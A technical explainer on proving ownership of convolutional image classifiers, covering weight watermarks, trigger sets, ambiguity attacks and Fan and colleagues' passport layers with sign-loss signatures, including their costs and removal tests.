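# Passport layers and keyed normalization for proving ownership of neural networks

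## Early ownership watermarks and the problem of rival claims (to 2019)

A neural network watermark is information that the owner of a trained model embeds in it so they can later prove the model is theirs. Owners need this proof because training is expensive, while anyone who obtains the weights (the numbers set by training) can copy the whole model for almost nothing. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) proposed a kind of watermark called passport layers for disputes in which a thief leaves the owner's watermark in place and produces a second one. The passport is a secret input from which the network computes some of its own settings, and with the wrong passport the network's accuracy collapses. The reasons for this unusual design lie in how image classifiers work and in what the watermarks of 2017 and 2018 could prove.

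### Kernels, channels and normalization

Nearly all work on passports uses convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A convolution layer holds a set of small filters, or kernels, often three positions high, three wide and as deep as the layer's input. The layer slides each kernel across the input and takes a weighted sum of the values under it at every position. Each kernel produces one map of numbers, called a channel, with large values wherever the kernel's pattern occurs. A layer with 64 kernels outputs 64 channels, which the next layer takes as its input.

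Different channels can run on very different scales, which makes training harder, so most of these networks put a normalization layer after each convolution. For every channel it computes

x̂ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where x is an incoming value, μ a mean and σ a standard deviation. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ standardizes the channel. The scale factor γ and the bias β then stretch and shift it. Together these two are the affine factors, one pair per channel, and ordinarily training sets them freely like any other weight. There are very few of them: a layer with 64 kernels of size 3 × 3 × 64 has 36,864 kernel weights and only 128 affine factors. But each scale factor multiplies an entire channel, and one with the wrong sign turns its channel upside down, so a handful of bad values can do a great deal of damage.

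Normalization layers differ in where μ and σ come from. During training, batch normalization computes them over the current batch of images and keeps a running average, which it applies when the trained network is in use. Group normalization splits the channels of a single image into groups and computes the statistics from that image, both in training and in use, so it has nothing to store. The choice matters when one set of weights has to run in two modes, because batch normalization's running average then mixes the statistics of both. When Fan and colleagues trained networks to work both with and without a passport, batch normalization gave good training accuracy but much worse test accuracy, so they switched to group normalization.

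### Bits in the weights, odd answers to odd images

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a string of bits into one convolution layer. They averaged the layer's kernels into a single kernel, so that reordering the kernels would make no difference, and flattened the result into a list of numbers w. The secret key is a matrix X with one row per bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each number in w by the matching entry of row j and adds up the products:

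b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

A penalty added to the training objective, E = E₀ + λE_R, embeds the desired bits. Here E₀ is the ordinary classification loss, λ is a small coefficient (0.01 in their tests), and E_R is the cross-entropy between the desired bits and the sums, after a sigmoid function maps each sum to a value between 0 and 1. X stays fixed while training adjusts the network's weights. A large network has many settings of its weights that work about equally well, so the penalty only has to steer training towards one that encodes the owner's string.

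The watermark that Uchida and colleagues tested in 2017 worked well on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The test error was 7.97% with a 256-bit watermark and 8.04% without one. All 256 bits survived fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, often for a new task) and the deletion of the smallest 65% of the layer's weights. Deleting 80% flipped two bits. Forcing the same bits into an already finished network, with no regard to the classification task, raised the error to 10.57%. Embedding another 256-bit string on top of the first corrupted 30.9% of the original bits in the earliest of the three layers they tried, but only 0.4% in the deepest. They left sturdier designs to future work.

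Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the watermark in the model's behaviour. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random class, such as "automobile", and added two of the images to every training batch. A set of chosen inputs with assigned labels is called a trigger set. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way from scratch gave all 100 images their assigned labels, while a network without the watermark did so for 7%. Test accuracy was 93.81% with the watermark and 93.42% without. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in a thousand classes, the watermarked network also gave every trigger image its assigned label, and test accuracy was 66.51% with the watermark and 66.64% without. Adi and colleagues then fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model on a different image collection, STL-10. When they put the original output layer back for the test, the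 model still gave 72% of the trigger images their assigned labels.

Reading Uchida's bits requires access to the model's weights (white-box verification), while checking a trigger set requires only the model's answers (black-box verification). With a trigger set, an owner can therefore test a suspect online service by sending it images and checking its answers. An owner can rarely get a thief's weights without a court order or something similar, so trigger sets are the more practical way to form a suspicion, whether or not they suffice as final proof.

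### Two claimants and one image

Most of this early testing concerned removal attacks, in which a thief changes the model (by fine-tuning, deleting weights, or overwriting) until the owner can no longer read the watermark. In an ambiguity attack, the thief leaves the original watermark in place and forges another that also passes the test, so a judge cannot tell from the watermarks which of the two owns the model.

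Researchers had met this problem in image watermarking two decades earlier. *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997) showed that, without agreed standards for watermarking procedures, anyone could claim any watermarked image. Craver, Memon and colleagues developed the attack in *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (1998) and named the underlying weakness invertibility. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja explained it plainly in *Digital Image Watermarking* the same year, using two characters called Good and Bad.

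Good has an original picture O and publishes O′ = O + g, where g is a faint noise pattern known only to Good. To prove ownership, Good subtracts O from O′ and shows that the remainder matches g. Bad has only O′. He leaves g in place, invents his own pattern b, subtracts it from O′, and claims that the result, F = O′ − b, is his original. Since O′ − F equals b, Bad's mark passes the same test as Good's. A judge can't settle the dispute by examining the private originals either. The difference O − F equals b − g, which correlates strongly with b, so Bad's mark appears even in O, which he has never seen. Good can likewise show that g appears in F, so neither has the stronger claim.

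Ratakonda and colleagues drew from this the practical rule that the more quantities a claimant may choose freely at the time of the test, the more room a forger has. A claimant who can supply only the seed of a standard random number generator has almost nothing to adjust, whereas one who supplies an "original" can adjust a whole picture. Uchida's scheme does badly by this measure. In the smallest layer of the 2017 tests, w had 576 entries, so the key for 256 bits was a matrix of 147,456 numbers, all chosen by the claimant.

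Craver and colleagues proposed non-invertible schemes as the remedy, some of which made the watermark depend on the original through a one-way function (easy to compute, infeasible to run backwards). In *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* (2003), Adelsbach and Sadeghi noted that Ramkumar and Akansu had already defeated one of these schemes without breaking its one-way function. If a detector sometimes finds marks that nobody embedded, a forger can try candidates until the detector accepts one. Adelsbach and Sadeghi recommended a cryptographic time-stamping service to establish which original came first, and pointed out that time-stamps make the watermark's invertibility irrelevant for this purpose.

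### Ownership verification as four processes

Fan and colleagues carried the idea of invertibility over to neural networks. They define an ownership verification scheme as a set of four processes:

1. Embedding, E, trains the network on the owner's data together with a trigger set T, a signature s, or both, and puts out a model with weights W. For a watermark like Uchida's, s consists of the extraction key and the bit string.
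2. Fidelity evaluation, F, measures the model's performance M on test data and returns True if it lies close enough to a target, |M − M_t| ≤ ε_f.
3. Verification, V, returns True if the claimed signature or trigger set shows up in the model with an error rate below a threshold ε_s.
4. Inversion, I, starts from the finished model and produces a new signature s′ or trigger set T′. It is a successful ambiguity attack if V accepts the forgery and F still returns True.

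A scheme is invertible if at least one such process I exists for it. The watermarks of 2017 and 2018 used the fidelity check only to confirm that embedding had not harmed the network. The 2019 definition makes it a condition that a forger has to meet, and the paper's main theoretical claim depends on that condition.

That claim is Proposition 1, which states that if the outcome of F does not depend on the signature or the trigger set, the scheme is invertible. The proof constructs a forgery without changing the trained weights. For a watermark in the weights, the forger picks a bit string different from the owner's and searches for a key that extracts it. A random string will do, since the chance that it matches the owner's unknown string shrinks exponentially with length. For a trigger set, the forger searches for images that the fixed model classifies under chosen labels. Both searches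 minimize the same error that the verifier measures. Because the weights are unchanged, accuracy on the real task stays the same and F returns True. The search needs no training data, and Fan and colleagues expect it to take little computation because it has far fewer unknowns than the network has weights.

This argument is incomplete as a proof because it assumes that a forger who minimizes the verification error will get it below the threshold. For Uchida's scheme, this is easy to show without an optimizer. The forger can draw a random row of the key and multiply it by −1 if the sign of its weighted sum gives the wrong bit. Anyone can therefore construct a key that yields any chosen bit string. Trigger sets have no such guarantee, although it is well known that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can usually push a fixed classifier to almost any label. Whether that is enough to forge a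 trigger set had to be tested by experiment.

### The forgeries of 2019

Fan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of about 91% accuracy with each kind of watermark and then attacked them. To forge a weight watermark, they froze the weights, chose new bits, and optimized the key X to minimize Uchida's cross-entropy penalty. Forging a 256-bit watermark took about 50 iterations and 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the model's training time. The verifier detected the forged watermark at a rate of 100%.

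For the trigger set, they picked ordinary base images at random, added noise scaled by a factor of 0.04 to make it invisible, and assigned random labels. They then adjusted only the noise until the frozen model returned those labels. This took about 100 epochs (passes through the forged set) and 100 seconds, or 5% of training time, and the model again returned the assigned label for every forged image.

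Both percentages imply a training run of about 33 minutes, so these were small models. The time needed to forge a key for a single layer depends on the size of that layer, not on how long the model took to train, so forging a key for a large model would probably take an even smaller fraction of its training time.

A forged watermark might still be distinguishable from a real one if it were more fragile. To test this, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked models on two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, and ran verification again. Before fine-tuning, all detection rates were 100%.

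| Watermark | Fine-tuned for | Accuracy on the new task | Real watermark detected | Forged watermark detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits in weights | CIFAR-100 | 64.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Bits in weights | Caltech-101 | 74.08% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger set | CIFAR-100 | 65.20% | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| Trigger set | Caltech-101 | 75.06% | 43.6% | 46.8% |

The forged trigger sets scored about three points higher than the genuine set. Fan and colleagues attribute this to their forging procedure, but the margin is too small to support a conclusion. The genuine set had no advantage, so the obvious way to tell the two apart, comparing their scores, does not work.

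Adi and colleagues had tested a different kind of rival claim, with a result that seems to contradict this one. Their pirate trained a new set of 100 images into an already watermarked model. Later fine-tuning removed much of the new watermark but left the original intact, which seemed to offer a way to identify the later claim. The 2019 forger altered the images to fit the model, whereas the 2018 pirate altered the model to fit the images, and changes made late in a model's life are easily undone by fine-tuning.

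Forged and genuine weight watermarks also differed. The entries of the forged key had nearly the same distribution as those of the real one, but the sums it extracted did not. This difference disappeared when the verifier reduced each sum to a bit, but a suspicious judge could look at the raw sums. A forger who expected this could presumably shape the sums as well, because the key has so many free numbers, but Fan and colleagues did not test this.

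A more serious reply to these attacks is to ask whose watermark came first. The definition with four processes does not include dates, but the full design by Adi and colleagues does. Before using the trigger set as proof, the owner publishes cryptographic commitments to it, which can be opened later but not altered, on a time-stamped public record. This prevents anyone from making up a key after seeing the model. The 2019 forgeries attack the trigger set without that record. If the owner had filed commitments before releasing the model, a forger's set would have a later date and should lose, much as Adelsbach and Sadeghi had argued for images. This works only if the owner filed in time and the judge trusts the record, so the proof depends on the record at least as much as on the watermark.

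Fan and colleagues wanted to use the model itself to resolve rival ownership claims. Proposition 1 applies only where accuracy is independent of the watermark, so they tried to make accuracy depend on the watermark by having the network compute the scale factors and biases of its normalization layers from the owner's passport.

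## The passport layer and the sign signature (2019)

An ordinary normalization layer stores its scale factors and biases as free parameters, so a thief who copies the model gets them too. Instead of storing them, a passport layer computes both from the kernels of the preceding convolution and from the passport, which the owner can give to users or withhold, depending on the deployment scheme. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) introduced this layer in *Digital Passport* in May 2019, some months before their paper on ownership disputes. At that point they mainly wanted to make a stolen model useless to the thief, and they treated proof of ownership as a last resort.

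The 2019 design divides a network's numbers into public kernels W_p, which anyone holding the model can read, and hidden affine factors W_h. A fixed function F computes the hidden factors from the kernels and the passport p, as W_h = F(W_p, p). Training never adjusts the hidden factors directly, so they change only when the kernels change.

### Computing the factors

For each passport layer the owner chooses two passports, P_γ for the scale factors and P_β for the biases. Each has as many channels as the preceding convolution expects in its input. The layer then computes

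γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

where W stands for the convolution's kernels and ∗ for the convolution itself. In other words, the network runs the passport through the convolution as if it were an image, and Avg reduces each resulting channel to the average of its values. A convolution with 64 kernels therefore produces 64 scale factors from P_γ and 64 biases from P_β, and the layer applies them to the real image's channels in the usual way.

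A toy case shows what a wrong passport does. A 1 × 1 kernel looks at one position at a time and simply mixes the input channels. Suppose there are two input channels and the kernel is (0.5, −0.3). With a kernel this small, the scale factor depends only on the average of each passport channel. If the genuine passport's channels average 0.8 and 0.2, then

γ = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34.

A forged passport whose channels average −0.4 and 0.6 gives

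γ = 0.5 × (−0.4) − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.38.

The two factors have about the same size but opposite signs. The sign matters because normalization is usually followed by ReLU, a step that replaces every negative value with zero. Suppose the bias is zero and the standardized value is 1.5 at a position where the kernel's pattern is strong and −1.5 at one where it is weak. The genuine passport turns these values into 0.51 and −0.51, which become 0.51 and 0 after ReLU. The forged passport turns them into −0.57 and 0.57, which become 0 and 0.57. The next layer then receives a signal only where the pattern is weak. A network can tolerate this in a few channels, but it fails when half the channels in several layers are inverted.

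The averaging also discards almost all the information in the passport. In the toy case, any two pictures with the same channel averages produce the same factor, however different they look. Forgers exploited this in 2022 and 2023.

### How training fits the kernels to the passport

The kernels are random at the start of training, so the scale factors and biases they produce from the passport are random too. The owner keeps the passport fixed while training adjusts the kernels in small steps that reduce the classification error. Each kernel affects that error both through the patterns it picks out of the training images and through the scale factor and bias it produces from the passport. A step that improved the first but ruined the second would raise the error, so training favors kernels that work well for both.

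In the 200-epoch runs of Fan and colleagues, the factors levelled off late in training, when the learning rate (the size of the steps) had dropped from 0.01 to 0.0001. From then on the kernels satisfied

Avg(W ∗ P_γ) = c_γ and Avg(W ∗ P_β) = c_β

where c_γ and c_β are constants that suit the task. These two equations are the whole of the link between model and passport. The passport leaves its trace in the kernels, because only kernels of this kind turn it into useful factors.

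The passport constrains the kernels only slightly. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that Fan and colleagues adapted to small images, has 256 kernels in its fifth convolution (Conv5), each with 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 weights. The passport imposes two linear equations on each kernel's weights, which leaves plenty of room for learning to recognize images. The measurements of May 2019 are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, protected networks with the right passport came within one percentage point of unprotected ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they ranged from about three points worse to four points better. The kernel weights also had nearly the same distribution as in an ordinary network, so a casual look would not reveal a passport.

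Passports were much harder to add to a finished model. When Fan and colleagues took a pretrained network and trained it further with passport layers, the sudden change in the affine factors disrupted it, and it ended up less accurate than a network trained from scratch. In one layer they plotted, the scale factors stayed at 0, the biases stayed near −0.5 and the weights stopped updating. They dropped this approach, so an owner who wants this kind of passport has to decide before the main training run.

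### Noise, one picture or many

The formulas work with any array of the right shape, so the owner has to choose a passport. The simplest choice is random noise, with each element drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A thief has practically no chance of guessing such a pattern exactly, but it contains no information about who made it. Fan and colleagues also worried that two random patterns might have similar averages. On an 8 × 8 map, nearly every pattern does average close to zero, because the average of 64 such numbers has a standard deviation of only about 0.07.

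To make passports from a picture of, say, a face or a company logo, the owner feeds it through a trained network of the same architecture and records the feature maps, which are the channels each layer outputs. The picture itself is the passport at the input, and the recorded maps are the passports at the later layers. But a thief who learns or guesses roughly what the picture shows can try similar pictures.

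The preferred option uses a set of N pictures. The owner records feature maps for all of them and picks one of the N at random for each passport layer. With L passport layers, there are N^L possible combinations, so even a thief who had the whole set would have one chance in N^L of guessing the right one.

The May experiments compared all of these on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet (a deeper design than AlexNet) that reached 92.72% accuracy without protection. For each setting, Fan and colleagues trained five networks and tried 1,000 fake passports on each, made in the same way as the genuine one. They also tested passports that controlled only the scale factors, only the biases, or both. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when a fake replaced the genuine passport. Random guessing scores 10%, so a fall of about 82 points means the network did no better than guessing.

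| The passport controls | Random patterns | One fixed picture | Shuffled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factors only | 48.4 | 33.5 | 76.0 |
| Biases only | 82.5 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| Both | 82.6 | 79.0 | 81.9 |

A single picture gave the weakest protection in every row. Some fake passports also worked much better than average. When the passport controlled only the scale factors, the best fakes reached nearly 90% accuracy, about the same as the genuine passport. Shuffled pictures are worth choosing because they protected the network about as well as noise when the passport controlled the biases or both factors, and they could still contain a face or a logo.

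Fan and colleagues used a second test to decide whether the passport should control the scale factors, the biases, or both. They gave the attacker the original training data and let him train the missing factors from scratch while the kernels stayed frozen. When the passport controlled only the scale factors, the attacker recovered to within a point of full accuracy. When it controlled the biases alone or both, he fell 23 to 27 points short on the ResNet. Fan and colleagues used both from then on.

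Odds of one in N^L offer less protection than they appear to. The experiments used 20 test images, and the later AlexNet had three passport layers, which makes 20³ = 8,000 combinations. A thief who had the pictures could try them all, measuring accuracy once for each, so the passport is secret only if the pictures are. Adding passport layers would help much more than adding pictures, since each new layer multiplies the number of combinations by N.

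In May the scheme had no signature to read. To prove ownership, the owner would put the passport functions back into the disputed network, insert the passport and show that the accuracy matched the expected figure. The owner could also add noise to more and more of the passport's elements and show that the accuracy fell along a curve recorded in advance. This shows that the claimant has a working passport and some knowledge of how the model responds to it, but it doesn't give the judge a name to read.

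### The sign loss

The ownership paper added one. Fan and colleagues assigned each channel i a bit b_i, either +1 or −1, and trained the network so that its scale factor γ_i would take that sign. The sign loss is a penalty added to the ordinary classification loss:

R = Σ_i max(γ₀ − γ_i b_i, 0)

The sum runs over all channels of the layer, and γ₀ is a margin, 0.1 by default. A channel adds no penalty if its factor has the prescribed sign and a size of at least 0.1. Otherwise, the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall.

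The toy case has a factor of 0.34. If its bit is +1, the first term in the bracket is 0.1 − 0.34 = −0.24, so the penalty is 0. If its bit is −1, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.34 = 0.44. A factor of 0.04 with bit +1 has the right sign but is too close to zero, so its penalty is 0.06. A factor of −0.38 has a penalty of 0 with bit −1 and 0.48 with bit +1.

Since the factor is not a free parameter, training can lower the penalty only by changing the kernel. Suppose the toy channel, with kernel (0.5, −0.3) and passport averages (0.8, 0.2), has the bit −1. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to subtract a multiple of the passport averages from the kernel. Subtracting 0.65 times the averages gives (−0.02, −0.43), and the factor becomes

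γ = −0.02 × 0.8 − 0.43 × 0.2 = −0.102,

which clears the margin. Real training gets there in many small steps, and the classification loss pulls on the same kernel all the while. The network has to find a use for a channel whose sign somebody else has chosen.

In AlexNet's fourth convolution, the sign loss moved the scale factors away from zero in both directions and spread the biases, which were mostly negative without it, more evenly around zero. Fan and colleagues report that this slightly improved performance, which they attribute to fewer channels having zero output.

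Like the 2017 watermark of Uchida and colleagues, the signature takes its bits from the signs of weighted sums. A forger could adjust the key to the earlier watermark one bit at a time, but here the same P_γ has to produce the right sign for every kernel in the layer. The network also uses these sums in its computation, so a forger has to get their sizes roughly right as well.

### Spelling a name in 256 channels

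Eight signs make one character of text in ASCII, the standard code that gives each letter a number. Reading a positive factor as 1 and a negative factor as 0, the first eight channels in a sample that Fan and colleagues printed from AlexNet's Conv5 decode like this:

| Channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned γ | −0.1113 | 0.2344 | 0.2494 | 0.4885 | −0.1021 | 0.3889 | −0.1225 | −0.3401 |
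| Sign | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Place value | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The bits add up to 64 + 32 + 16 + 4 = 116, the code for the letter t. The next channels give 104, 105 and 115, the codes for h, i and s. These four letters begin "this is an example signature", which has 28 characters including spaces and needs 224 of the 256 channels. The code that Fan and colleagues released fills any unused channels with random bits. Conv5 can hold at most 32 characters, and AlexNet's three passport layers, with 384, 256 and 256 channels, can hold 896 bits in total.

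Only the sign of each factor carries the message. The letter i occurs twice in the sample, and its first channel has a factor of −0.1007 in one place and −0.1657 in the other. Of the 23 negative factors in the sample, nine lie between −0.10 and −0.13, just past the margin, while the smallest of the 25 positive ones is 0.1585. Without the penalty, training on the classification task would probably have made many of those negative factors positive.

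Passport schemes still usually encode the signature in signs. *CHIP* (2025), for example, describes the same training objective, and the owner extracts the signature from the signs of the passport-derived values.

### Why the signs seldom flip

A thief might try to remove the signature by training the model further, but in the 2019 tests the signs held up well. Fan and colleagues explained that a scale factor has to pass through zero to change sign. Near zero the channel's output almost vanishes, so the gradient (which determines how training adjusts each number) almost vanishes too, and the factor loses the momentum it needs to cross. They had seen no counter-examples but had no proof; a footnote describes a rigorous one as "under investigation".

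The argument has a gap, because the gradient that moves γ across zero need not fade as γ approaches zero. The layer's output is γx̂ + β, where x̂ is the standardized input. The gradient that flows back through x̂ is multiplied by γ, so it does fade. But the gradient on γ itself is multiplied by x̂, which has no reason to be small, so it vanishes only if something later in the network blocks it. ReLU can block it when γ is near zero and β is negative, because the whole channel is then negative, and ReLU turns it into zeros and passes no gradient back.

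This would account for the pretrained network of May 2019, which got stuck with scale factors at 0 and biases near −0.5. It explains less of the final design, where the sign loss had made the biases more balanced and many channels would have had a positive bias. The margin may matter more there, because each scale factor starts at least 0.1 from zero and fine-tuning tends to move weights only a little. The persistence of signs is best treated as a regularity that Fan and colleagues observed in small networks under ordinary further training. The conjecture offers no protection against someone who flips the signs deliberately, beyond the loss of accuracy he might suffer.

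### What a wrong signature costs

That loss can be large. An unprotected AlexNet scored 91.12% on CIFAR-10, and one carrying the signature "this is an example signature" scored 90.89%. With the partly wrong signature "thhs iB an xxxpxX sigjature", accuracy fell to 82.83% according to the results table, though the text gives 82.23%. With a wholly wrong string of symbols, accuracy fell to 11.44%, barely better than guessing.

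The partly wrong string looks more damaged than it is, because a single wrong sign can change a letter: i and h, for example, differ in one bit. Comparing the printed characters with the original suggests that about 20 of the 224 bits had changed, which lowered the network's performance by eight points. Fan and colleagues allowed AlexNet a drop of 3% in the fidelity check, so even this nearly correct string would fail it. They chose that threshold after seeing the results, which one of the conference's reviewers called "very ad hoc".

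They also flipped the signs of randomly chosen scale factors. Accuracy dropped sharply in most of the models once at least half the signs in a layer were wrong. When they flipped signs in all three passport layers of AlexNet, accuracy fell to around 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, the same as random guessing.

These results are meant to support Proposition 2, the counterpart to Proposition 1. Proposition 2 states that a scheme is non-invertible if the outcome of the fidelity check depends on the signature or trigger set that the claimant presents, and if any forged passport shifts the accuracy by more than the threshold ε_f.

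The passport layer clearly meets the first condition. The second nearly assumes the conclusion, because it requires every forgery to fail the fidelity check, which is the claim in doubt. The paper has no theorem establishing this, only experiments on the forgeries that Fan and colleagues tried. Random passports and scrambled signatures are weak attacks. Another reviewer of the paper described a stronger one in 2019, in which a forger who knows how verification works and has the data for it could keep the weights fixed and train a new passport with the owner's objective.

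## Three ways to deploy a passport, their cost and the first tests (2019–2021)

To train a new passport for someone else's model, as the reviewer suggested, a forger needs the model's kernels and some data. The genuine passport also helps, and whether he can get it depends on where the owner keeps it. Fan and colleagues proposed three schemes, V1, V2 and V3. In V1 every user receives the passport with the model. In V2 and V3 the owner keeps the passport, and the model runs without it.

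### Who holds the passport

For V1, the owner trains the network with its passport layers and adds the sign loss, a penalty that encodes the signature in the signs of the scale factors. Users supply the passport every time they run the network. Fan and colleagues regard this as automatic verification, since the network works only with the right passport. They concede that the scheme is intrusive because every user has to keep the passport safe.

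V1 is the only one of the three that makes a stolen copy useless without the passport, since the weights alone classify no better than guessing. However, the kernels and passport are both fixed after training, so anyone who has them, even a single dishonest customer, can compute the factors once, store them in ordinary normalization layers, and pass on a network that needs no passport. The owner could still prove ownership of such a copy by putting the passport layers back and reading the signature.

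Having the passport proves very little in V1, because every customer has it. Only the text encoded in the signs can identify the owner, and it has to be a name or a string that the owner put on record beforehand. The code that Fan and colleagues released embeds random bits in a passport layer unless the owner supplies text, and random bits support a customer's claim as much as the owner's.

V2 trains one set of kernels to work both with ordinary normalization layers, which store their own factors, and with passport layers. Training alternates between lowering the classification loss without the passport and lowering both the classification loss and the sign loss with the passport in place. The owner then removes the passport layers and ships the remaining network, which runs like any other.

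In a dispute, the owner needs access to the suspect model's weights, which Fan and colleagues expected law enforcement to request. The verifier puts the passport layers into the suspect model and computes their factors from the model's kernels and the owner's passport. The signs of the scale factors should match the signature, and the model's accuracy should stay the same (the fidelity check). This works on a stolen copy because it contains the original kernels, which were trained to fit the passport.

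V3 adds a trigger set to V2, so the owner can establish grounds for suspicion through queries before demanding the weights. The passport then provides stronger evidence. By default, the released code uses trigger images that Adi and colleagues had published, which is convenient for research, but a real owner would want a private set.

| | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users receive | Model and passport | Model only | Model only |
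| Owner trains for | One mode, with the passport | Two modes in alternation | Two modes and a trigger set |
| Verifier needs | Weights and passport | Weights and passport | Query access first, then weights and passport |
| Stolen copy without the passport | Guesses | Works normally | Works normally |

An owner therefore could not achieve both aims of 2019 together. Stopping unauthorized use required handing out the key, so an owner who kept the key secret had to ship a model that anyone could run.

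### Training and running time

Fan and colleagues timed the schemes on CIFAR-10 with a single Nvidia Titan V graphics card. They report training times in seconds per epoch, and for ResNet-50, a larger network, they give only the increase over an unprotected network.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50, increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 8.4 | 31.1 | – |
| V1 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 10% |
| V2 | 19.0 | 67.2 | 182% |
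| V3 | 21.4 | 70.7 | 191% |

Training an AlexNet for 200 epochs took about 28 minutes without protection and 63 minutes with V2. V1 adds little training time because its only extra work is the small computation that turns a passport into factors. V2 more than doubles the time because it trains the same kernels for both modes, and V3's trigger images add a little more.

These totals are trivial for a network that trains in an hour. The percentages matter more, because they would apply to the whole training bill of a large model. V2 added 182% to the training time of ResNet-50, compared with 116% for ResNet-18 and 125% for AlexNet. Fan and colleagues describe the ResNet-50 result as consistent with the smaller models, but the increase is considerably larger, and three networks are too few to establish a trend. They argue that the extra training time is acceptable because it falls on the owner,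 who wants the protection. One reviewer of their paper doubted that people would use the method in practice, given how much it complicated both training and verification.

Users of V1 face a smaller slowdown on every run, which Fan and colleagues put at about 10%. Their timings give 9% for AlexNet and 13% for ResNet-18. A user could avoid most of this slowdown by computing the factors once and storing them, but a thief could remove the passport the same way.

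The paper reports no extra running time for V2 and V3, but only some of its measurements fit this. ResNet-18 took 1.71 seconds unprotected, 1.87 with V2 and 1.88 with V3, an increase of nearly 10%. Group normalization may account for some of the increase, since it computes its statistics at run time instead of using stored ones. Some of it is probably noise. V2 and V3 do exactly the same work when they run, yet AlexNet took 0.830 seconds with one and 0.881 with the other.

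### The price in accuracy

Passport layers alone reduced accuracy very little, but the change of normalization that V2 and V3 required reduced it more. Batch normalization had failed with two modes, so Fan and colleagues used group normalization for these schemes and for a second unprotected network trained for comparison. The table gives their 2019 accuracies in percent.

| | Unprotected, batch norm. | V1 | Unprotected, group norm. | V2 | V3 |
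|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.12 | 90.91 | 90.88 | 89.44 | 89.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.85 | 94.62 | 93.65 | 93.41 | 93.26 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.26 | 68.31 | 65.09 | 64.09 | 63.67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.25 | 75.52 | 72.06 | 72.15 | 72.10 |

V1 lowered accuracy by at most 0.73 percentage points, and on one network it made no real difference. In the last row, V2 lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about four points, since without a passport the owner would have used batch normalization and scored 76.25%. Comparing V2 only with the unprotected group normalization network hides this loss, because V2 scored slightly higher than that network. On CIFAR-10 the full loss from V2 was between 1.4 and 1.7 points.

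A network with V2 or V3 also has two accuracies: deployment accuracy, which users get, and verification accuracy, which the network reaches with the genuine passport inserted. The fidelity check compares the two, so a large gap would count against the rightful owner. The results table has only one accuracy for each network.

In most cases, a passport also made a model somewhat harder to adapt to a new task, which affects honest licensees as much as thieves. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 networks for Caltech-101, the unprotected ResNet-18 with batch normalization reached 78.98% accuracy and the one with V1 reached 72.13%. When they fine-tuned for CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 with V2 reached 63.84%, compared with 69.40% for the unprotected version with group normalization. The one clear exception was a ResNet-18 with V1 fine-tuned from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, which beat the unprotected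 network by two points.

### Attempts to remove the signature

The same fine-tuning runs served as the first removal test. Before fine-tuning, the verifier read every signature correctly in all three schemes. Afterwards, the detection rate was still 100% in most cases. The lowest was 99.91%, for AlexNet with V2 trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

Fan and colleagues say that a signature counts as detected only if every bit matches, but the 99.91% figure must be the share of matching bits. They trained each model five times, so the share of networks with a fully matching signature could only be a multiple of 20%. Five AlexNets with 896 bits each carry 4,480 bits, so 99.91% corresponds to four wrong bits, and at least one of the five networks would have failed verification under the strict rule. A sensible judge would overlook a few wrong bits, because an unrelated network has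 practically no chance of matching 892 of 896.

The trigger sets in V3 did much worse. Every network gave all its trigger images the assigned labels before fine-tuning. The next table shows the percentage that still got those labels afterwards.

| Original training | After fine-tuning for the other CIFAR set | After fine-tuning for Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 24.67 | 57.67 |
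| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.00 | 78.67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12.50 | 13.67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 6.33 | 4.67 |

With ten possible labels, random answers would match about 10% of the time, so the CIFAR-10 ResNet had lost nearly all of its trained responses to the trigger set. Fan and colleagues present the trigger set as a complement to the passport, and it is useful against a thief who runs the model unchanged. If the thief fine-tunes the model first, the owner may never have grounds to demand the weights, and without them cannot check the signature, even though it survives fine-tuning well.

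The second removal test was pruning, which sets a network's smallest weights to zero. Fan and colleagues used "class-blind" pruning, which ranks the weights of all layers together. With 60% of the weights pruned, nearly all the signature could still be read, while test accuracy had fallen by 5 to 25 points. With 90% pruned, the detection rate was about 70%.

An unrelated network would match about half the bits by chance. For an AlexNet with 896 bits, that is 448, with a standard deviation of about 15, so a 70% match, or 627 bits, is far too high to be a coincidence. But if the errors were spread evenly, an eight-bit character would survive intact only about 6% of the time. The name would be unreadable, and the owner would need a record of the original string to compare with. The thief's model would also be badly damaged.

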